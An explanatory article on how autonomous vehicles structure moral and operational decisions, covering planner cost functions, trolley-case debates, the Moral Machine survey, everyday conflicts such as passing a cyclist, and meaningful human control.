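# Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles: how moral and operational considerations are structured and separated

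## The driving task, the system that performs it, and its levels of decision

An autonomous vehicle has software that performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. The software steers, brakes and accelerates. It also has to make choices that human drivers make by judgement, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how long to wait behind a stopped van before going round it. Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles is the design and assessment of such choices where they bear on safety, the law or fair treatment. The field draws on robotics, traffic psychology, law and moral philosophy, which divide up driving in different ways.

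Most of the choices are undramatic. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented experts on automated driving with this case. A passenger is riding to the office in an autonomous vehicle for an important meeting and, at the current speed, will arrive on time in 20 minutes. The car then comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing from either side for safety reasons, and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

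The car can stay behind the cyclist, which is legal but delays the passenger, or it can cross the double line and pass. Each minute at half speed delays the passenger by half a minute, so following the cyclist briefly hardly matters, but following for the whole trip would turn 20 minutes into 40. The description does not include the length of the double line.

### From sensor data to steering

Suppose the car runs on a modular system, with separate software for perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localisation layer matches these data against a map to determine the car's position. Perception software detects and classifies the objects in the scene and estimates their positions and speeds. In this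 case, it detects one cyclist ahead, moving at half the car's speed. Prediction software forecasts where each road user will be over the next several seconds. The planner then produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each moment, and control software converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Each part works only with what the previous one passes on. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that an object detector typically outputs a box around the object and a label, and drops the rest of the scene. So the planner receives a box labelled "cyclist". It gets no information about whether the rider is a child or has just looked over one shoulder unless somebody designed the interface to include it. Each part also passes on its errors. In Kapse's example, software that misclassifies a traffic light can then plan a path that ends in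 a collision.

Many planners work by generating a large number of candidate trajectories and then eliminating all but one. For a sense of scale, *Waypoints Matter* (2026), a study of how to generate the candidates, worked with a budget of 4,000. Behind the cyclist, some candidates ease off early and stay in lane, some brake late, and some swing out across the yellow line. *RACP* (2024), which describes a planner for traffic whose next moves are uncertain, sets out what happens next. The planner prunes the invalid candidates, gives each survivor a cost J(τ), where τ stands for the trajectory, and picks the cheapest:

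τ* = argmin J(τ), taken over the trajectories that remain after pruning.

The pruning step discards candidate trajectories that violate a constraint, which is a limit that an acceptable trajectory must not cross. One such constraint is avoiding collisions. The planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) compares the car's position on a candidate at a given moment, such as 0.1 seconds ahead, with the predicted position of each obstacle at that moment, and discards the candidate if they overlap. Engineers could also make it a constraint that no part of the car may cross the yellow line. The planner would then reject a candidate that puts one wheel over the line for half a second as well as one that spends ten seconds in the opposite lane, however much time either would save.

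A cost function, by contrast, is a formula that adds up the disadvantages of a trajectory so that the planner can pick the one with the lowest total. *An Autonomous Driving Framework for Long-term Decision-making and Short-term Trajectory Planning* (2020) includes a typical entry, departure from the desired speed. In a simplified example with invented figures, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 25 km/h, and the planner looks eight seconds ahead. The cost is the number of seconds lost plus a weight times the hardest braking, in metres per second squared. One candidate trajectory slows early and gently, losing 2.25 seconds and braking at 1. Another holds its speed and brakes late, losing 1.5 seconds but braking at 4. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 2.75 and 3.5, so the planner picks the gentle trajectory. Lowering the weight to 0.1 changes the totals to 2.35 and 1.9, and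 the planner picks the one that brakes late.

Whoever chose that weight may have been thinking only about ride comfort. But the late-braking trajectory also leaves the car about ten metres closer to the cyclist, and the formula has no term for closeness. If the engineers want the cyclist's unease to count, they have to add a penalty for it or set a minimum gap.

### When one network does the work

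An end-to-end model is a neural network trained to turn sensor data into driving actions or trajectories, without hand-written intermediate stages. The best-known commercial example is version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, it replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. Customers' cars running this software are only partly automated, since a human has to supervise throughout. Developers commonly train end-to-end models in two phases. The network first learns to copy human drivers. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward signal, then pushes it towards wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions, with particular attention to rare and dangerous situations.

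Whether a purely imitative model of this kind waits behind the cyclist depends on what the recorded drivers did in similar places, and then on what the reward favoured. The model contains no line of code about double yellow lines, and no weight that an engineer can look up afterwards. Kapse says the main drawback of this approach is that it is often hard to find the source of an error or to justify a decision.

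End-to-end and modular systems differ less sharply than their names suggest. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many influential end-to-end models have considerable internal structure, including maps of occupied space, representations of individual objects and sometimes safety filters. UniAD, for instance, has recognisable components for detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. It is end-to-end because its developers optimise all of them together for the quality of the final plan, whereas developers of a modular system would tune each part to its own target. So there may be no simple answer to whether a given car has a separate planner. This matters more than it used to because, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular systems by 2024 and 2025, including in passenger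 comfort.

### Strategic, tactical, operational, moral

The usual terms for a driver's decisions come from research on human drivers. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided driving into three kinds of task, which Salvucci summarises in *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture*. Strategic processes cover higher-level reasoning and planning, tactical processes govern safe interaction with the surroundings and other vehicles, and operational processes handle the controls to keep the car stable. The three normally run together, as when a driver watches a traffic light and stops for it, which involves both tactical and operational processes. Michon arranged them in layers, with the higher ones coordinating and constraining those below.

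Engineers adopted this scheme in SAE J3016, the industry standard that classifies driving automation. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the standard treats choosing a destination and general route as strategic, detecting and responding to objects and events as tactical, and steering, braking and accelerating as operational. According to *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the user of an automated car determines the strategic tasks, directly or by setting objectives for the software, and the automation performs the tactical and operational ones.

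None of Michon's three levels has an obvious place for fairness or for the duty not to hurt anyone. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, extended the scheme upwards to norms and values, as part of an account of how people can remain in control of automated systems and answerable for them. They also replaced the tasks in Michon's levels with reasons, the considerations that justify an action, ordered by how closely each one bears on the vehicle's behaviour. In their example, a driver steering right intends to make that turn, but also to leave the motorway, to get home, and to go to bed early so as to work well the next day, and each of these intentions explains the steering. Laws and social norms are more distant still, and shape behaviour by constraining such plans and intentions.

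Suryana and others later called the added level "moral" or "normative" and included in it both ethical principles, such as avoiding harm, and social or legal norms.

| Level | Why the car brakes | Who typically holds the consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Passing here would break the law, and running close behind could endanger the cyclist | Lawmakers, the public |
| Strategic | The car is keeping to the planned route and can absorb some delay before the meeting | The passenger, the designers |
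| Tactical | Following at a distance is the chosen manoeuvre; overtaking is not | The cyclist and other road users, the passenger |
| Operational | The car has to lose half its speed smoothly before the gap closes | The designers |

The right-hand column follows the pattern that Suryana and colleagues report, which is only a tendency. The same consideration can also belong to different levels. For example, saving time is strategic when it determines the route and tactical when it determines whether to overtake.

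The levels also do not match the software modules one to one. A navigation program handles the strategic level, the planner most of the tactical level, and the controller the operational level, but no module in the standard list handles the moral level. Harm and fairness can affect the trajectory only through a constraint, a term in the cost function, the training data, or a component that a developer has added for the purpose.

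Which considerations should enter at the moral level depends partly on one's moral theory. Consequentialists judge an action by its outcomes, so they would consider it right to cross an empty lane to pass a cyclist if doing so left the people affected better off than waiting would. Deontologists judge an action by whether it respects duties and rules, which apply even when breaking them would have good results. Virtue ethicists consider what a person of good character would do, in this case perhaps a patient and considerate driver.

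Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, briefly explains why ethics based on duties, consequences or virtue is hard to program. Duties conflict, as when protecting a vulnerable road user means breaking a traffic rule. Adding up harms requires someone to decide whose risk weighs more, and nobody has a good way to quantify virtue.

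### Four ways to keep things apart

People who propose separating moral and operational considerations mean at least four different things by it. In this context, "operational" usually covers all the engineering of planning and control, which is much broader than Michon's lowest level, also called operational.

The most modest is for an analyst to list the considerations that bear on a manoeuvre and label each one as moral, strategic, tactical or operational, as in the table above. This is a way of thinking about the car and need not change its software.

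A second proposal is to give ethical evaluation its own software component, with its own inputs and outputs. Suryana's dissertation does this with a supervisory layer that runs alongside an existing planner and controller and evaluates trajectories against human reasons, so no new controller has to be designed. When the vehicle is behind the cyclist, the planner would still produce candidate trajectories, and the added layer would assess how well they served the cyclist, the passenger and the law.

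Separating moral from engineering decisions can also mean that different people or institutions make them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that control and responsibility in automated driving may be spread among the government, regulatory bodies, manufacturers and the driver. In the cyclist case, a legislature gives the double line its legal force, a road authority decides where to paint it, a manufacturer sets the weights in the cost function, and the passenger chooses where and when to travel. On this reading, some of them make the moral decisions and others make the engineering decisions, regardless of where the results appear in the code.

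Finally, the levels can be tested separately. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes viewing and building autonomous systems in three layers and certifying each layer with methods suited to it. It adds that an assessor sometimes needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may exceed the speed limit because its software has the limit wrong, or because speeding briefly is the only way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would record the same speed in both cases. Likewise, a track test can establish that a car keeps a given distance from a cyclist, but it would take a different kind of examination to establish whether the car does so to protect the cyclist or because the distance happens to suit its braking.

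A developer can adopt any of these without the others. A team might label every consideration carefully and then add them together in one cost function. A regulator might reserve the decision about whether a vehicle may ever cross the yellow line, but let a single neural network learn the answer.

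## Choosing the cases to design for: crash dilemmas or everyday conflicts

Engineers who want a car to handle moral choices usually start from an example, and the example affects what they build. Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, started from an unavoidable collision. In their design, the user picks an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or altruism, on the car's screen. In a dangerous situation, the car works out which manoeuvres it could perform and takes a safe one if there is one. The software compares the manoeuvres against the user's theory and the stored legal requirements only if every manoeuvre leads to a collision.

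This software would never apply the user's theory when the car is behind the cyclist, because staying in lane is safe. The ordinary planner alone would have to handle the passenger's delay, the cyclist's unease and the double yellow line. Suryana and colleagues had to ask about all three because they started with the cyclist case.

### Trolleys, a tunnel and a bus on a bridge

Crash dilemmas came into the field from moral philosophy. In 1967 Philippa Foot described a runaway trolley whose driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In a later variant, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. People commonly accept turning the trolley but reject pushing the man, although both trade one life for five. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) points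 out that some philosophers reserve the name "trolley problem" for the puzzle of why these judgments differ.

Writers on autonomous vehicles have mostly borrowed single cases from the trolley problem without addressing the puzzle itself. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, calls these "trolley cases" and gives three conditions for them: a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the agent can still choose who is harmed, and the outcome of each choice is certain.

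The best-known version for cars is Jason Millar's tunnel problem of 2014. You are riding in an autonomous car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Millar asked both what the car should do and who should decide, since a designer who settles the matter in advance makes an end-of-life decision on the passenger's behalf. In a readers' poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, 64% said the car should carry on and kill the child. When asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the designer or manufacturer. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) reported two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave such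 decisions to human drivers rather than to AI.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that better engineering will not make crash ethics unnecessary. Even a car with perfect sensors cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up from behind if it is stopped at a traffic light with queued vehicles on all sides. The car can take the safest path while a crash is avoidable, but once injury is unavoidable, how it crashes depends on logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier.

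In Goodall's main example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for the car alone. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works if the bus driver steers back but will probably end in a severe crash for both. To compare these options, the software needs a probability and a severity for every possible outcome. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severities the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale. Unlike a trolley case, the example has three options and uncertain outcomes, so objections to trolley cases do not automatically apply to it.

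### The Moral Machine and what people say they want

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants in such cases was the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. Visitors judged dilemmas in sets of thirteen. In each dilemma, a self-driving car was about to kill one of two groups, depending on whether it swerved or stayed on course, and the visitor chose which group to spare. One dilemma in each set was entirely random. The other twelve came from 26 million possibilities, and two of them focused on each of six characteristics of the potential victims: gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species and number. The team also compared swerving with staying on course, passengers with pedestrians, and people crossing legally with jaywalkers, for a total of nine comparisons.

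Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, drawing on about 40 million decisions by some four million people in 233 countries and territories. For each comparison, they estimated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than the other, averaging over the other features of the scene. For example, if people spared the younger group 75% of the time and the older group 25%, the estimate would be 0.5. Worldwide, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

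The strength of these preferences varied by region, and the researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. Respondents in the first, which included North America and much of Europe, leaned more towards letting the car stay on course. In the second, which included East Asian and Islamic countries, respondents had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger one for sparing people who were obeying the law. Latin American and French-speaking countries made up most of the third, where respondents had a stronger preference for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Respondents from poorer countries were also more lenient towards jaywalkers.

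In an earlier survey, reported in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but prefer not to ride in them. Himmelreich describes this as a social dilemma. If buyers refuse cars they consider ethical, they may slow the adoption of a technology that would make everyone safer.

Later experiments have tended to reproduce the main preferences found in the Moral Machine. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews virtual-reality studies in which people again favoured humans over animals, larger groups over smaller and younger people over older, although pavements and crosswalks could affect whom they were willing to sacrifice. It also repeats a common criticism of the Moral Machine, that it relied on simplistic two-way choices in a game-like setting. Some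 researchers have kept that format, as in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, which reused the original pictures and told participants to answer on gut instinct. Others have changed it, as in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), where groups discussing how to program a car could also choose a rule that treats all lives equally, which the Moral Machine did not offer.

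A more serious problem arises when researchers use the averages as a standard. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) ran up to 10,000 generated dilemmas on each language model and scored it by its distance from the human averages on all nine comparisons. As *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) points out, replications of this kind implicitly treat human consensus as the moral benchmark, and the models' answers vary substantially with their architecture and training. The human averages include a preference for people of higher social status, so a model that ignored status would score as less aligned on that comparison. Yet Millan-Blanquel and colleagues note that governments and the engineering association IEEE prohibit discrimination by characteristics such as age, gender and profession. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang,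 Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses moral experiments more selectively. It extracts only widely recognised principles, combines them with social-science theory, and checks whether a driving system's behaviour in unavoidable collisions changes as those principles require when the scenario changes.

### The objections, premise by premise

A judgment about a trolley case can be applied directly to a self-driving car only if real crashes resemble trolley cases in the ways that matter. Critics have argued, for several reasons, that they do not.

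The outcomes of real crashes are uncertain. Nyholm and Smids imagine a truck heading straight for a car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving into an elderly pedestrian. It cannot determine how heavy the truck's load is, whether the truck driver will brake in the last half second, how slippery the road is, or whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Many people who would refuse to hit the pedestrian if death were certain might accept a 1% chance of it, but trolley cases do not involve such judgements about risk.

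In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, Davnall (2019) argues that with the limited information a car would have, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving because of the way tyres grip. If so, the car's response need not depend on who is in front of it. Goodall, by contrast, holds that at highway speeds it is often more effective to combine braking with swerving. But Goodall deliberately assumes nearly perfect sensing, so the two disagree partly about how much information the car would have.

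A person at a trolley switch decides alone and within seconds. Nyholm and Smids observe that the morally important decision about a car comes at the planning stage, when engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens can take into account anything they like. Himmelreich adds that these people disagree deeply and will continue to, so the problem is political and they need a fair compromise more than a correct answer. Earlier driving decisions also matter, because a car that had slowed down on the way to Millar's tunnel might have been able to stop for the child.

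Trolley cases also normally leave out who is responsible for the danger, but after a real crash people want to know whose fault it was, and courts have to decide. In the truck example, it plausibly matters that the truck driver left the lane and that the pedestrian did nothing wrong. Nyholm and Smids say that nobody programming a car can ignore responsibility, but they do not say how much it should matter.

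A weaker but popular objection is that such dilemmas are too rare to bother with. Goodall made it in a later article, from 2016, but Himmelreich rejects it because even rare situations will occur over enough driving, and the car will do something in them whether or not anyone planned it. Himmelreich argues instead that a car is unlikely to face an unavoidable crash and still have real control over who gets hurt. At low speed the car has time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger, so the harms are unequal. At a speed that would surely kill the passenger, the car may have no time to steer. Himmelreich admits that this argument depends on engineering facts that philosophy cannot settle.

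### Can an unrealistic case still isolate a principle?

Keeling (2019) replies in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that trolley cases could be useful even if no car ever met one. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Similarly, an artificial case can show that some feature of an action matters morally, and that feature may also matter in messier cases.

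Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. An autonomous vehicle can brake and let the motorcyclist hit and kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd. If only minimising harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, which suggests that causing a death is worse than allowing one. Keeling is arguing against a paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who called avoiding harm the "main safety goal" of any driver. Keeling takes this to mean that nothing else matters, which is a stronger claim than they made, but the example does count against that stronger claim.

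On this view, uncertainty is a separate problem. The standard model of choice under risk gives each outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Trolley cases help settle the values before the probabilities are applied.

This can be tried on the truck and the pedestrian. Suppose that all five passengers will certainly die unless the car swerves, and that swerving certainly saves them. Count each passenger's death as 1 and the killing of the pedestrian as *w*, and let *p* be the probability that the pedestrian dies. The car should swerve if

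*p* × *w* < 5.

Someone who refuses to swerve when *p* is 1 must set *w* above 5. If *w* is 20, the same person would swerve at a 10% risk, because 0.1 × 20 is 2, which is below 5. Keeling's model can therefore explain why people judge the certain and the risky case differently, which Nyholm and Smids treat as a difference in kind. But if *w* is 100, the total at a 10% risk is 10, and the car should not swerve. Refusing to swerve when *p* is 1 is compatible with both weights, so it shows that killing counts for more than letting die but not how much more, which a planner would need to know.

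Keeling's method also depends on trusting people's judgments about artificial cases. Joshua Greene found that although most people reject pushing the heavy man off the footbridge, a majority accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track. It is hard to see why this difference should matter morally. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Himmelreich cites, suspects that intuitions about trolley cases respond to morally unimportant features. Physicists can find where the ideal gas law fails by measuring real gases, but we have no comparable way to find where a moral principle fails.

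Keeling concedes that algorithms which take trolley cases as input and return permitted actions assume knowledge a car will not have, and need explicit rules that learned driving models lack. The principles drawn from these cases are meant for the car's designers, who would weigh them along with engineering and public acceptance. That is a reasonable use for trolley cases, but designers who rely on them alone will have no numbers to work with and will have considered very little of the driving a car does.

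### A crosswalk with a blocked view

Himmelreich proposes starting from ordinary situations, for two reasons. Software must be given a speed because it can't follow the advice "slow down" by feel, as a human driver can. A manufacturer's choice also applies at every crosswalk its cars approach, so it has a larger overall effect than one driver's habits.

A car approaches a crosswalk at 50 km/h, and a parked van hides the kerb. The figures below assume that a pedestrian could step out when the car is 10 metres away, and that the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. The delay is calculated assuming that the car brakes gently, drives 20 metres at the lower speed, and then accelerates gently.

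| Speed at the van | Distance needed to stop | If someone steps out 10 m ahead | Delay per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | The car hits them at about 44 km/h | None |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | The car hits them at about 28 km/h | 0.6 seconds |
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | The car stops in time | 2.1 seconds |

A two-second delay is trivial for one trip. But if a fleet passes a million such crosswalks a day, slowing to 30 km/h adds over 580 hours to its passengers' total daily travel time. If a pedestrian steps out at that moment once in 100,000 approaches, slowing also prevents ten collisions a day. Most people would probably accept the delay for that benefit, but they might not at a crosswalk where someone steps out once in a hundred million approaches. Somebody has to decide how high the risk must be before the cars slow down.

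The software could use the neighbourhood and the time of day to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to appear, but this may be unfair. Himmelreich points out that damages in US law depend partly on the victim's lost income, which gives manufacturers a reason to program cars to drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. Copying human drivers doesn't avoid the problem, because studies have found that drivers' willingness to yield varies with the pedestrian's age and race and with the income of the area. Also, once pedestrians learn that a car always stops, some might step out on purpose, which would make records of human driving a poor guide.

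### A left turn across oncoming traffic

Where traffic drives on the right, a car turning left has to cross the opposite lane. Suppose that it needs four seconds to clear that lane and that oncoming cars arrive at random, one every three seconds on average. The planner has to decide how long a gap to wait for. If it accepts any gap of *T* seconds or more, and *q* is the number of oncoming cars per second, the average wait is

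(e^(*qT*) − 1)/*q* − *T*.

With a five-second gap, the car waits about 8 seconds on average and clears the lane with at least one second to spare. With an eight-second gap, it has four seconds to spare but waits about 32 seconds. The longer gap better protects the passengers and oncoming drivers, but it makes the people queuing behind wait longer.

A third option is to start turning in a gap that is too short and count on the oncoming driver to brake. Human drivers sometimes let others through, and a prediction model trained on their behaviour could learn to predict this. The planner would then treat space as free when it is free only if the other driver yields. Even without a crash, the car would take priority from someone who had the right of way, and a driver who failed to brake in time would suffer for the planner's mistake.

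The choice also changes during the turn. Edging forward shows the oncoming driver that the car is about to turn, but leaves less room if that driver does not slow down. If somebody is crossing the side road, the car may have to stop halfway through the turn, with its side exposed to traffic. A planner that checks the side road only after finding a gap could therefore create an emergency, even if each decision looked safe on its own.

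### Asking people about everyday driving

What people say about everyday cases is still difficult to interpret. Cecchini and colleagues analysed ratings from 457 professional ethicists, who either read short stories or watched video clips of the same events. In one scenario, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor collision.

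Good character raised acceptability ratings by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, and avoiding a collision raised them by 1.05. The effect of obeying traffic rules depended on the format. Participants who watched the clips rated obeying the rule higher than breaking it (4.94 versus 3.28), but those who read the written version rated breaking it higher (5.17 versus 3.79). A developer who used only the written version could therefore have concluded that ethicists want cars to run yellow lights. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver, although the experiment cannot confirm this.

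The ethicists' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference to how they weighed character, rules and consequences. Cecchini and colleagues take this as a sign that people can agree about ordinary driving without first agreeing about moral theory. The finding is encouraging, but the ratings concerned human drivers, and character had the largest effect. An autonomous vehicle's driving style can look considerate or aggressive, but the vehicle has no equivalent of being an abusive parent.

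### Putting a set together

A design team needs a set of cases. It can compare candidates by how often they occur, how bad the outcome could be, whether they involve conflicting values, and whether the car could perceive the facts they depend on. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Case | Frequency | Worst likely harm | Values in conflict | Could the car perceive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
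| Tunnel | Extremely rare | Death | One life against another | The child, yes; that either choice is certain to kill, no |
| Doctor or criminal in the road | Extremely rare | Death | Equal treatment against supposed social worth | No |
| Bus on a bridge | Rare | Death | Safety of one vehicle's occupants against another's | Mostly, as estimates |
| Crosswalk with a blocked view | Daily | Death | Pedestrian safety against delay | Yes, it can detect that its view is blocked |
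| Left turn | Several times a day | Death | Delay against other drivers' safety and priority | Speeds and gaps, yes; intentions, only roughly |
| Cyclist and double line | Common on some roads | Death | Safety, law and punctuality | Mostly, within sensor range |

The choice of cases should weigh frequency and severity together. A conflict that arises once per trip and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone causes ten times as many deaths as a certainly fatal dilemma that arises once in ten million trips. This favours designing mostly for ordinary conflicts, while still including a few crash cases like Goodall's, written with probabilities instead of certain outcomes.

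Some frequent and dangerous situations need almost no moral analysis. Suryana and colleagues cite United Nations guidelines that compare automated vehicles with a competent and careful human driver in situations such as another car cutting in. Everyone benefits if the vehicle avoids that collision, so ordinary safety testing can deal with it. Cases need more thought when protecting or helping one person leaves another worse off.

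Perception is most useful for checking whether a case description assumes more than the car can detect. In the cyclist example, the description states that the opposite lane is empty. Suppose the car overtakes at 50 km/h, the cyclist is riding at 25 km/h, and the car has to gain 30 metres on the cyclist to pull out, pass and return. This takes about 4.3 seconds, during which the car and any oncoming car at the same speed each travel 60 metres. The car therefore needs to detect at least 120 metres of clear road before it pulls out. If a bend hides everything beyond 80 metres, the car cannot detect whether the lane is empty, and the case should not assume that it can.

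## Listing what a vehicle should consider and at which level

Once a design team has chosen its cases, it has to list what the car should take into account in each one. For the cyclist case, most people would name the cyclist's safety, the double yellow line and the passenger's meeting. They might not think of the drivers queuing behind, or the extra fuel that slow traffic burns. The team also needs a test for what belongs on the list, because almost everything about a drive matters to somebody. Suryana and colleagues took their test from the theory of meaningful human control, which was originally about weapons.

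### From weapons to cars

Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Critics object that such weapons can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants, that it is wrong to let a machine decide who dies, and that nobody may be responsible when one kills the wrong people. In response, the campaign group Article 36 proposed that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars accepted this principle, but *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the principle required.

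Having a person somewhere in the process is not enough to ensure human control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to the outcome but hardly controls it. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have little time and incomplete information, and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes.

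Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see that someone outside needs help and recognise this as a reason to go out, but be unable to act on it because of the phobia. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

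The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A car could fail in the same way. Suppose it keeps well back from cyclists only because most cyclists in its training data rode on narrow roads. On a wide road it would drive up close, although the cyclist is just as easy to hurt. So even on narrow roads, its behaviour does not track the cyclist's safety.

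The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio specify that this person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does. The decision that makes someone responsible may come long before the harm. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving.

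A person can have control in this sense without operating the vehicle. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as an alignment between a system's behaviour and people's reasons, rather than a direct causal link. So a lawmaker can have some control over a car that stays behind the cyclist because of the law. The theory requires the relevant reasons to be human but does not settle whose they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also consider meaningful human control necessary but not sufficient for a good system, since a car could respond reliably to the people who control it and still serve a bad aim.

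### Near and distant reasons

To make the choice of reasons less arbitrary, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered reasons by how closely they bear on the vehicle's behaviour. They treat this order as a continuous scale and the four levels as convenient divisions of it, so someone with another purpose could use three or six. Nearer reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action, but only their position relative to other reasons matters. For example, a rover on Mars responds to its operator's steering about 14 minutes late, but the intention to steer is still the nearest reason for the turn.

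The scale helps to explain what went wrong in 2016, when a partly automated Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver had switched on Autopilot, and the car did as instructed, so it tracked the driver's nearest intention. But it did not track the driver's intention to arrive safely, because it neither detected the lorry nor stopped when the driver failed to respond to its warnings. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met, since the driver had to take responsibility for a system whose limits they may not have understood.

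Researchers have only begun to measure any of this. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports an experiment in which 24 people repeatedly overtook traffic in a simulated partly automated car. In each automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened. The harder the driver and the automation pushed against each other on the steering wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. This measures how well a car tracks its driver's most immediate reasons, but the same method cannot be used for cyclists or lawmakers, who do not hold the steering wheel. Suryana's dissertation includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control.

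A reason's distance from the action also doesn't show how important it is. The intention to brake gently is very close to the action but often trivial, while the duty not to injure anyone is distant but usually decisive. The scale can therefore organise a list of considerations, but someone still has to write the list and set the priorities.

### Eighteen interviews

Suryana and colleagues asked experts to list what a vehicle should consider. They approached 35 people, found through their professional networks and then through referrals, and 18 agreed to take part. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, in fields such as motion planning, safety validation, human factors and ethics. Only one specialised in law. Seven participants came from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from the United Kingdom and one from Israel. The article describes the sample as coming from seven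 countries, but that is the number of countries in which the team approached people.

The interviews took place by video call. The interviewer read the questions aloud and did not react to the answers. The first three questions were what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how these might affect its plan. The experts then watched a video of the cyclist case and answered questions about it.

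To analyse the answers to the opening questions, the researchers divided the transcripts into separate statements. For each statement, they recorded the behaviour the expert recommended, the reason for it, whose reason it was, and the level it belonged to. For example, slowing down near pedestrians is a behaviour, and protecting vulnerable road users is a reason for it. If an expert gave no explicit reason, the coders inferred one from the context. They could also assign a statement to several levels. The researchers took the levels from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio but developed the categories themselves by grouping similar statements.

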